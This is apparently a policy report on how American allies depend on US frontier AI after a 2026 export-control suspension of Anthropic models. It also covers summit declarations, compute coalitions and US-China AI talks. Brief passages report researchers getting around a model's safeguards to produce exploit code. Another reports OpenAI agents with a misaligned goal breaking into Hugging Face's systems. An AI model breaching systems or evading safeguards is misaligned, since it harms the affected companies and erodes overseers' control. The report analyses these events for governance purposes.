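The allies' dependence became much more visible in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them.

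The US government learned of their report, and on the afternoon of 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including the company's own foreign employees.

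Americans also lost access, although the directive didn't bar them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. In its own tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied allied users an ability that a Chinese competitor already offered them. British users were also suspended, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

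Allied governments objected within days. On 14 June the European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and argued that the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the suspension a significant step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign services. Tom's Hardware reported that politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands were by then calling frontier models critical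 infrastructure.

G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the United States' recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He asked the United States to share its best models, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. European leaders also wanted Washington to treat Europe as a trusted partner. The National (2026) reported that the partners in such a scheme might be countries or companies, and that one purpose would be to strengthen G7 members' cyber defences.

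The EU continued to cooperate with the United States. On 25 June, while both models were still suspended, the Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration on the EU's behalf (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Bitter (2026) observes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that G7 members intend to pursue independence and cooperation at the same time.

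On 26 June the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Under the terms that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced, Anthropic would tell the government about malicious use, search for security risks and deal with them, and contribute to standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

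Anthropic committed to giving government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assigning staff to work with them, supplying computing power for their research, and quickly reporting serious ways around its safeguards. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it blocked more harmless requests too. The commitments were between an American company and its own government, and they included no promise to warn allies of another suspension or give them any part in the decision.

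Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the allies were collateral damage. On this account, the administration was worried about domestic cybersecurity and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. The breadth of the shutdown and the later terms fit that explanation. It is a worrying one for allies, because they can at least bargain when Washington wants something from them, but in June there was nothing they could have conceded to get the models back.

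### Four ways to depend less

A European government that owned a data centre full of Nvidia chips would still have lost Fable 5 on 12 June, and would have needed another model to run. Chips and models therefore call for separate preparations, and governments have roughly four ways to make them:

| Approach | What a government gains | What it has if Washington cuts off access |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access | American models and chips on agreed terms | A promise, and perhaps some notice |
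| Mutual dependence | Influence over things that American companies need | The ability to retaliate, usually slowly |
| Reserve capacity | Installed chips and a model that it can run itself | Basic services on a weaker model |
| Independent frontier project | A frontier model under its own control | That model, but possibly no new chips |

Negotiated access is the cheapest response, and the G7's trusted-partner idea is one version of it. A useful agreement would include a notice period, continued service for hospitals and similar users, and a clear account of what could trigger a suspension. Some obvious technical fixes could backfire. An identity system that admits trusted foreigners, for example, also makes it easier to exclude foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality in June, it could have kept serving Americans, and only foreign users would have lost access. American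 customers would then have had much less reason to press for its return.

Mutual dependence is a strategy of making a cut-off harmful to the United States as well as to its allies. Leicht generally favours this approach along with access deals, and Joshi recommends a similar one, managed interdependence. Macron made a commercial version of the argument at Evian, warning that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access. Allied governments have influence through Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory, but a threat to withhold these is credible only if the countries that control them act together. The Elcano Royal Institute notes that the lack of a cohesive European policy on semiconductors weakens Europe's bargaining position.

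A state that wants reserve capacity needs enough chips to keep important services going, and an open-weight or domestic model to run on them. Leicht's cost estimates imply about $100,000 for each Blackwell-class chip, including its share of the data centre. A site with 100,000 of them would therefore cost around $10 billion, which several governments could afford together and some could afford alone. On the earlier assumptions about performance, such a site could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

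Leicht is sceptical of settling for a model a few months behind the frontier. A country can import the best models while they remain available, Leicht argues, and if they become unavailable, a second-best model won't protect it from those who have them. This argument doesn't account for a temporary interruption like the one that began on 12 June. Access was normal again in July, and an older model could have done much of the work in between. Leicht's objection is much stronger if the cut-off is lasting, especially if the strongest models become important weapons.

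### A coalition that hosts compute

In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie proposal published four days before the suspension, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that no democracy, not even the United States, can build the necessary infrastructure alone. They propose putting more of the world's compute in allied democracies through a coalition that would pool locations, electricity, capital and supply chains.

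American allies remain far behind the United States in AI computing power. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major cluster of AI chips in operation.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of data centres to learn why companies choose one country over another, and found that speed mattered most. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, a greater loss than if its electricity price doubled. The chips and other computing equipment account for most of the cost and are about equally expensive everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference.

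The United States and the United Arab Emirates top the resulting ranking, and Germany comes last. India is fifth but would rise to second if it built a year faster. These results suggest that a government can attract compute more effectively by speeding up permits and grid connections than by offering a moderate subsidy.

Allies with more local data centres would have more legal power over the compute on their soil and be more valuable to American companies. But the sites would still need American chips, and perhaps American operators. The proposal suits a government that trusts the United States and wants a larger share of its success. The coalition would also require less of its members than a joint frontier project. A country can host a data centre without agreeing with the others about what model to train, and if one member leaves, the rest keep their sites.

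### What an independent frontier project would take

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a more ambitious form of pooling in its 2025 *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, in which middle powers would combine resources to develop advanced AI themselves. Leicht has since tried to put a price on reaching the frontier, and arrives at about $500 billion over four years:

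| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Compensation and subsidies to limit a domestic backlash | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented and repurposed compute for the early months | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents at the start | $3 billion |

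Leicht warns that the figures for chips and data centres could be far off, but expects them to be the right order of magnitude. They are based on the assumption that the project would need about as much compute as one major American developer had already scheduled. The project would have few customers at first, but would need many chips for experiments.

If each chip is worth 2.3 H100s, as CSIS's conversion implies, three million chips would equal nearly 7 million H100s. That is about a third of the world's stock, which Epoch AI estimates at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. But the chips would arrive over several years, and if the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would make up only about 5 percent of it after two years. The project could reach the frontier and then need another large round of spending to stay there.

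The cost, $125 billion a year, is high but not impossible. It is about half a percent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht considers the most likely members. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But those companies can expect revenue from their spending, whereas the allied governments' project might never produce a competitive model.

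Even with enough money, the project would have to buy its chips from Nvidia, and Washington could refuse the export licences once it took the project seriously. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members would threaten to withhold lithography machines, raw materials and possibly memory if the United States blocked their chip purchases. Nvidia would suffer from such a dispute, so it would have a reason to lobby for the project.

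The members' threats protect the project less than they seem to, because American threats would take effect faster. Blocking an Nvidia shipment would delay the project at once, while withholding a lithography machine would mainly reduce what a factory could make later. Much of the immediate harm would also fall on a Taiwanese company, since most advanced chips are made in Taiwan. Withholding memory chips would do more harm and do it sooner, but only if South Korea joined, and Leicht doubts that it would reliably do so while it depends on American security guarantees. The members might still deter American officials from refusing licences casually, as long as those officials thought the project was unlikely to succeed and so not worth a fight.

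Washington could also break up the coalition without refusing anything, by offering one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht thinks Britain might accept. The plan would therefore have members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, with no way to take them back if they left. A government facing an election would find this hard to accept. The trusted-partner idea already gives each government a reason to seek its own arrangement. The EU joined Pax Silica during the Fable 5 suspension, so it is unlikely to start with a project that treats the United States as an adversary.

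Members would also have to agree on who controls the model. Leicht would give a small group of researchers the freedom to run the project like a private company. Each country would appoint a senior official, a "project czar", to represent its interests and explain the work to its government. This could protect the researchers from constant political bargaining, but it leaves open the hardest decisions, such as whether to sell the model abroad, use it for military purposes or delay it after a worrying safety test. A voting rule would formally settle disputes over these decisions, but a government that had paid tens of billions of dollars and lost the vote might still refuse to host the chips.

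Leicht doesn't expect the project to happen, and invites sceptical readers to read the plan as showing why it won't. The case for the project depends on frontier models becoming decisive for national power and the United States becoming too unreliable to supply them. The return of Fable 5 after less than three weeks weakens the second premise a little, because the administration showed it was willing to reverse itself, but allies still have no assurance about what would happen next time.

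### Joint testing across separate stacks

Allied governments can work together on safety without owning a frontier model or sharing a supply chain. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. They still work on how to test models.

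The network has run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. The first, in 2024, used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. In later exercises, the institutes examined how well safeguards worked in ten languages, and how to test AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. If two institutes get different results from the same model, they can find out whether the language, the scoring or the test setup caused the difference. This makes it easier for the institutes to trust each other's later findings.

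Separate stacks are only a minor obstacle to this kind of work. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, and an institute using Huawei's chips should get nearly the same results as one using Nvidia's, apart from small numerical differences. The work doesn't require anyone to reveal how many chips a country owns or let a foreign inspector into a data centre. Chinese testers could therefore find the same methods useful, although China doesn't belong to the network.

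Closed models are harder to test because testers need the developer's permission and, since June, perhaps the American government's as well. The Fable 5 directive applied to all foreign nationals, which, on the terms Anthropic described, would include British government testers. A standing exemption for recognised safety institutes would be a sensible early request for allies in any access deal. It would be a small concession for Washington, which would also benefit because foreign testers may find flaws that American ones miss.

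The G7 gave this work some political support at Evian. Bitter reports that the leaders agreed to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, and to encourage more exchanges between their cybersecurity agencies. They also discussed sharing information about AI incidents, according to Brookings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the leaders for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. Such a forum could build on the network's methods, but test results alone wouldn't oblige anyone to stop training a dangerous model.

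### Broker or another racer

Allies that pooled their resources could use them to help the United States and China agree on limits, or to compete with both. Their public statements so far point more towards competition. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the G7 leaders that their countries should produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. Macron wants to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian governments. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies must lead, partly because authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures and so cause a catastrophic accident. Bitter points out that the G7's framework for cooperation leaves out China.

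An independent frontier project would probably make the allies another competitor in the AI race. It would change the leaders' behaviour very little while it was far behind, but Leicht considers it worth the money only if it catches up, which is when another competitor makes a race more dangerous. The measures meant to hold the coalition together would also make the project hard to stop, because governments that could recover their investment only by finishing the model would have a strong reason to vote against a pause.

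An allied frontier AI project could in theory help restrain AI development, because the allies could offer to halt it if the United States and China accepted verified limits, which would give them more to bargain with than they have now. But the offer would have little influence until the project was close to success, which Leicht thinks would take about two years from launch if all went well. Until then, the project would also depend on American officials tolerating it, so its members could hardly advertise it as a way to put pressure on Washington.

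Allies without a frontier model could still broker between the United States and China if they had things that both sides need and both sides had some confidence of being treated fairly. The allies could contribute trained testers, independent monitoring equipment, and a site where American and Chinese inspectors could bring their own chips to check each other's training runs. A modest reserve of compute would let the allies' experts practise these methods and make the allies less vulnerable to pressure in the meantime.

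Fair treatment is the harder part, because China has reason to see many of these countries as on the American side. The Netherlands has restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China largely at Washington's request, and Britain, which coordinates the testing network, declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, as did the United States. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates might be more acceptable as hosts, but all three belong to Pax Silica. The allies are therefore better placed to help carry out an agreement that Washington and Beijing already want than to persuade them to make one.

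## Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris, and what later declarations show

Britain's refusal to sign in Paris makes it a less convincing broker, but it doesn't show that chips played any part in the decision. The Paris statement is one of a series of AI summit declarations. The United States and Britain both endorsed the first, in 2023, and the most recent, in 2026.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley and Paris

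The series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China (UK government, 2023), agreed on a declaration about the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* gave developers of unusually powerful AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. It encouraged them to test their systems and to be open about how they would measure and limit harmful capabilities, especially to prevent misuse and loss of control. These measures were voluntary, but the United States and China had at least endorsed the same description of the danger.

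The Paris summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, had a much broader subject. Its statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, has six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- making AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration
- steering AI towards good effects on work
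- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- coordinating international governance

The Paris summit's most concrete results were side projects. Some participants launched a platform to support AI in the public interest, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

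The Paris declaration mentions compute mainly as one of the resources that the public-interest platform would help provide. It contains nothing about export controls or frontier AI. On safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to reliable information and working on transparency. No government had to test a model, report a training run or admit an inspector, so the United States and Britain would have given up almost no freedom of action by signing.

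News reports commonly said there were 61 initial signatories. The Canadian copy lists 60, made up of 57 countries, the Vatican, the European Union and the African Union Commission.

Some critics thought the statement too weak. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that it failed to build on the safety commitments of previous summits and contained no tools for holding companies accountable. She was more positive about the summit's work on sustainability. Her criticism on safety seems right, because governments had said at Bletchley that the developers of the most powerful systems should test them, and the Paris statement did not repeat this.

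### The American reasons

The United States declined to explain why it did not sign, according to the Law Gazette. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentioned reports that American officials had raised concerns about the wording, which was said to include references to "sustainable and inclusive AI".

Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit fits those reports. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias. He still wanted international rules, but ones that would foster the technology instead of strangling it. A government with these views had enough reason to turn down a statement about inclusion, sustainability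 and global governance, regardless of which chips it used.

In the speech, Vance promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with chips designed and manufactured there. He said the country already had every component of the AI stack, but that claim overlooks its dependence on Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. He also warned other countries that working with authoritarian regimes on technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

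The warning was plainly aimed at China, but Washington was willing to sign documents alongside Beijing at other summits. The Biden administration did so at Bletchley, two weeks after tightening its chip controls on China, and the Trump administration did so in New Delhi a year after Paris. The clearest difference between Bletchley and Paris was that President Trump had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit.

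### The British reasons

Britain gave its reasons the same day. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) quotes a spokesman for the prime minister, who complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't adequately address harder questions about national security. The spokesman added, "This isn't about the US." Alex Norris, a minister, also denied that Britain was siding with Washington.

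Five months later Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this account almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Twycross added that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Britain therefore had no general objection to sustainability, one of the subjects that reportedly bothered the Americans.

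The two governments gave nearly opposite public reasons for refusing to sign. The Law Gazette observed that Britain seemed to find the text too "wishy-washy", while Vance complained about too much regulation. Britain's position was coherent, but refusing to sign did nothing to make the text stronger. The fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal did harm, and titled its response *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

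Whether Britain also wanted to please the new American administration is hard to establish, because a government with that motive would probably have denied it. Repeating an explanation for five months doesn't make it more likely to be complete. The best evidence is what Britain did in New Delhi.

### Do compute blocs explain the signatures?

If reliance on American chips explained who signed in Paris, the countries that rely on them should have followed Washington. Most of them didn't:

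| Country | Main source of AI chips | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American designs, mostly made in Taiwan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Britain | American designs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea | American designs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France, Germany, India | American designs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Huawei and other Chinese designs, plus American chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |

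The first tier of the AI Diffusion Rule is a larger sample, covering 18 allies and partners. Sixteen of them signed in Paris. The other two were Britain and Taiwan, and Taiwan can seldom sign such documents because most governments don't recognise it as a state. Britain is therefore the only real exception, and it relied no more on American chips than Canada or Australia did.

China's signature also fits the theory poorly, since the main division in AI hardware is between China and the United States. Being unable to buy the best American chips may even have made a statement that favoured wider access and opposed market concentration more attractive to China. Chinese officials in Paris wanted a part in setting global rules and criticised Western limits on access to AI, according to Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*. Signing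 also required China to give up nothing, so it doesn't show that Beijing would accept limits on its own training.

The timing also doesn't support a simple link between fragmented supply chains and refusal to sign. The American and Chinese supply chains were already separating when both countries signed the Bletchley declaration. They separated further in the year after Paris, during the dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip, yet both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

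Fragmentation could still harm cooperation. American allies could sign in Paris without risking their chip supply because the statement threatened nothing that Washington cared much about. But if countries wanted a treaty to cap training, the United States could use chip licences to put pressure on them. Pax Silica's June statement in favour of growth over strict regulation is a mild example of countries aligning with Washington. Its 35 signatories may have agreed with it anyway, but it shows that Washington can collect signatures on AI policy through a group that exists to secure hardware.

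The Paris refusals are good evidence that the United States and Britain disliked the statement, and that the new American administration was hostile to the kind of governance it described. They are very weak evidence of how either government would respond to a narrow, verifiable limit on frontier AI. Britain complained that the statement didn't deal with national security, which such a limit would address.

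### New Delhi: more signatures and a weaker text

The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). This time the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration.

Reported totals differ mainly because countries kept joining. On 21 February there were 88 endorsers, which Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two organisations. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. A copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Colombia joined later, and the list from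 India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

Of the 60 signatories listed in the Canadian copy of the Paris statement, 52 also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The eight that didn't include South Africa, Nigeria and Thailand. The 40 that endorsed only the New Delhi declaration include the United States, Britain, Russia, Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia. A text that all of these governments could accept was unlikely to require much of any of them.

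The declaration places few demands on its endorsers. It covers seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science, and under most of them the endorsers "take note" of some charter, platform or set of principles. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "safety" and "frontier" don't appear at all. On security, the endorsers recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They add only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important.

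The endorsers also promise to develop a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". This phrase wouldn't prevent a verification agreement, because a sovereign state can consent to foreign inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missiles. But in New Delhi nobody agreed to inspections, and a government that didn't want inspectors in its chip factories could cite the phrase to refuse them.

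The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated on 10 February, already contained the sovereignty clause and the voluntary wording nine days before the summit's declaration, so the clause wasn't a last-minute concession at the summit. The draft doesn't show who had asked for either.

### What the extra signatures cost

The three declarations became broader and less specific about dangerous AI as the number of signatures grew:

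| | Bletchley | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers, including organisations | 29 | 60 | 92 |
| Frontier AI | Developers have a special responsibility to test it | Praise for earlier summits | Nothing |
| International governance | Governments should work together on the risks | Support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Shared understanding that respects sovereignty |
| Binding duties | None | None | None |

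Britain invited a small group to Bletchley, while people from more than 100 countries attended in Paris. The later hosts had many more potential signatories, so the totals alone don't prove that governments gave up content to gain signatures.

The American endorsement is better evidence of a trade. The New Delhi declaration omits the words "sustainable" and "inclusive", which had reportedly troubled American officials in Paris, as well as the Paris commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance. White House Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios attacked that dialogue at the New Delhi summit for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

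Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* considers the American endorsement of the summit's declaration noteworthy. The endorsement is less surprising given that the declaration contains no global governance to reject. Washington probably still wouldn't have endorsed the Paris wording, so wider agreement seems to have required weaker content on governance.

Most of the Bletchley declaration's safety language on frontier AI had already been dropped by the time of the Paris summit. Dropping it did not persuade the United States to sign and may have contributed to Britain's refusal. The later declarations removed no enforceable protection, because Bletchley had none, but governments lost a shared statement that the most powerful models are dangerous and that specific parties should test them. Such a statement would be a useful starting point for an agreement on limits, and the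 most recent one dates from 2023.

Britain's endorsement is the hardest to reconcile with its earlier reasons. It refused to sign the Paris statement because the text was vague about global governance and said too little about national security, then endorsed a declaration that is vaguer and says less about both. Perhaps it had decided that holding out achieved nothing, or didn't want to offend India. Britain also made the same choice as the United States at both summits. Two summits are too few to prove that it was following Washington, but they weaken its claim that the Paris decision had nothing to do with the United States.

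The New Delhi summit also brought out two different meanings of sovereignty. Kratsios urged countries to pursue "real AI sovereignty" by owning and using the best technology available, most of it American. He thought complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country, and said of the infrastructure American companies build abroad, "They build it; it's yours." By that standard, a government with a data centre full of Nvidia chips is sovereign even if Washington can cut off its access to American models. The Fable 5 suspension came less than four months after the speech.

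### The United Nations and a new organisation in Shanghai

Discussion of the dangers of frontier AI has moved to the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI, made up of 40 independent experts from every region. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to open in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the experts warned that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late for governments to act on it.

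In September, the panel published its first brief on a single subject. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's announcement of the brief, the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. The experts didn't predict a severe loss of control, but they warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable agents. They also suggested that companies may no longer be able to treat AI safety as an internal matter, because a failure in one country could threaten others.

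This is much closer to the subject of Bletchley than anything in the New Delhi declaration. The panel can't compel governments to act, but it could give rival governments an independent description of a danger. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and wither if they lose the balance between the two. The September brief examined a failure at an American company. A comparable incident in China would test whether the experts could get the evidence and publish their findings.

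China also proposed a forum of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, which gives WAICO a firmer legal basis than any of the summit declarations. WAICO's stated aims are still general. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists international cooperation, global governance, and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair.

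WAICO overlaps with the United Nations more than it challenges it. It is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, but its members undertake to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. Of the ten founders named in news reports, six had also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia.

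Some competition could remain over which body drafts technical standards or gets the attention of busy ministries. A small government may not have enough AI specialists to send to Geneva, Shanghai and every summit. If WAICO's members first agreed on a position within the organization, they could also bring it to the UN dialogue as a bloc.

WAICO's more direct competitor is the American programme for exporting AI. Xi presents the organisation as an answer to the Global South, and China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Kratsios offered the same countries development finance and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers to help them use American systems. Both governments are trying to influence which technology these countries learn to use, because engineers who train on one country's models and software will find it easier to keep buying from that country.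 Five thousand places is a small number, but Huawei has too few chips to export, so for now China can compete more easily with models and training than with hardware.

Neither WAICO nor the UN bodies have the power to count chips or inspect data centres. The United States hasn't joined WAICO, and it rejects the kind of governance the UN dialogue exists to discuss. A limit on frontier training would have to start with the United States and China, though these forums could publicise evidence or bring other countries into an agreement later.

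## What the United States and China have agreed while separating their hardware

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Two months later American officials said the two presidents also wanted humans involved in any major military decision. None of these measures limits the AI models either country may train or requires chip inspections.

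### From the first talks to the Washington summit

Around 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and their teams held what China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. It was the first only within those consultations, because officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

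Because the AI talks are part of trade negotiations, officials could offer a concession on tariffs or export controls in return for progress on AI. But a dispute over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. President Trump sounded much less interested in public. He told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, before meeting President Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

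Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI development to stay "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as some openness to setting boundaries. The opening was very limited, since a government can favour human control and still build models as fast as it can. Roytburg notes that the phrase closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before, and that it let Beijing present itself as the responsible party.

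Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that countries start with small agreements all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. The United States and China went straight to a two-country version of the alert system.

### Comparing the September texts

Both governments published accounts of the summit, the Americans late on Friday 25 September and the Chinese on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from each:

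| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the older term, according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said Xi had agreed to use the new name too. The Chinese government continued to write "AI" in both September and November.

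The difference could matter in practice because most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, and there would be no incidents involving such AI to report through the channel yet. The two governments presumably mean the same thing, but they would need to put their definition in writing before an official had to decide whether to use the channel.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Neither government had announced a separate meeting by early December. Yonhap thought the American text probably referred to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The presidents discussed AI there, but they had about an hour and also talked about trade, Iran and Taiwan. If that was the promised exchange, it left little time for technical questions.

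### The incident channel

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a line between leaders. But most AI incidents will start inside companies, so each government would also need its own companies to report quickly and someone with the authority to decide what to pass on.

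Nothing published so far indicates whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. China might have been able to help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team used an open Chinese model because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked its attempts to defend itself.

Each government could check part of the other's compliance. Regular test calls would show whether the other side answers, which is a concern because China declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Each government could also compare the warnings it received with incidents that later became public, but it could not count the incidents that the other kept hidden.

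Separate compute stacks probably make such a channel more valuable. If Chinese developers train on Huawei chips in Chinese data centres, American cloud and chip companies will see fewer of their problems, so Washington will depend more on what Beijing chooses to report. But models also cross borders, so an American company that runs a downloaded Chinese model might discover a dangerous flaw before the developer does, and Washington would then have to warn Beijing.

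ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, the two countries also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. The ministry's one-page statement gave few details. The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but a military hotline would be the natural way to ask whether an unexpected drone attack was deliberate or caused by a software fault.

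### "Minimum guardrails"

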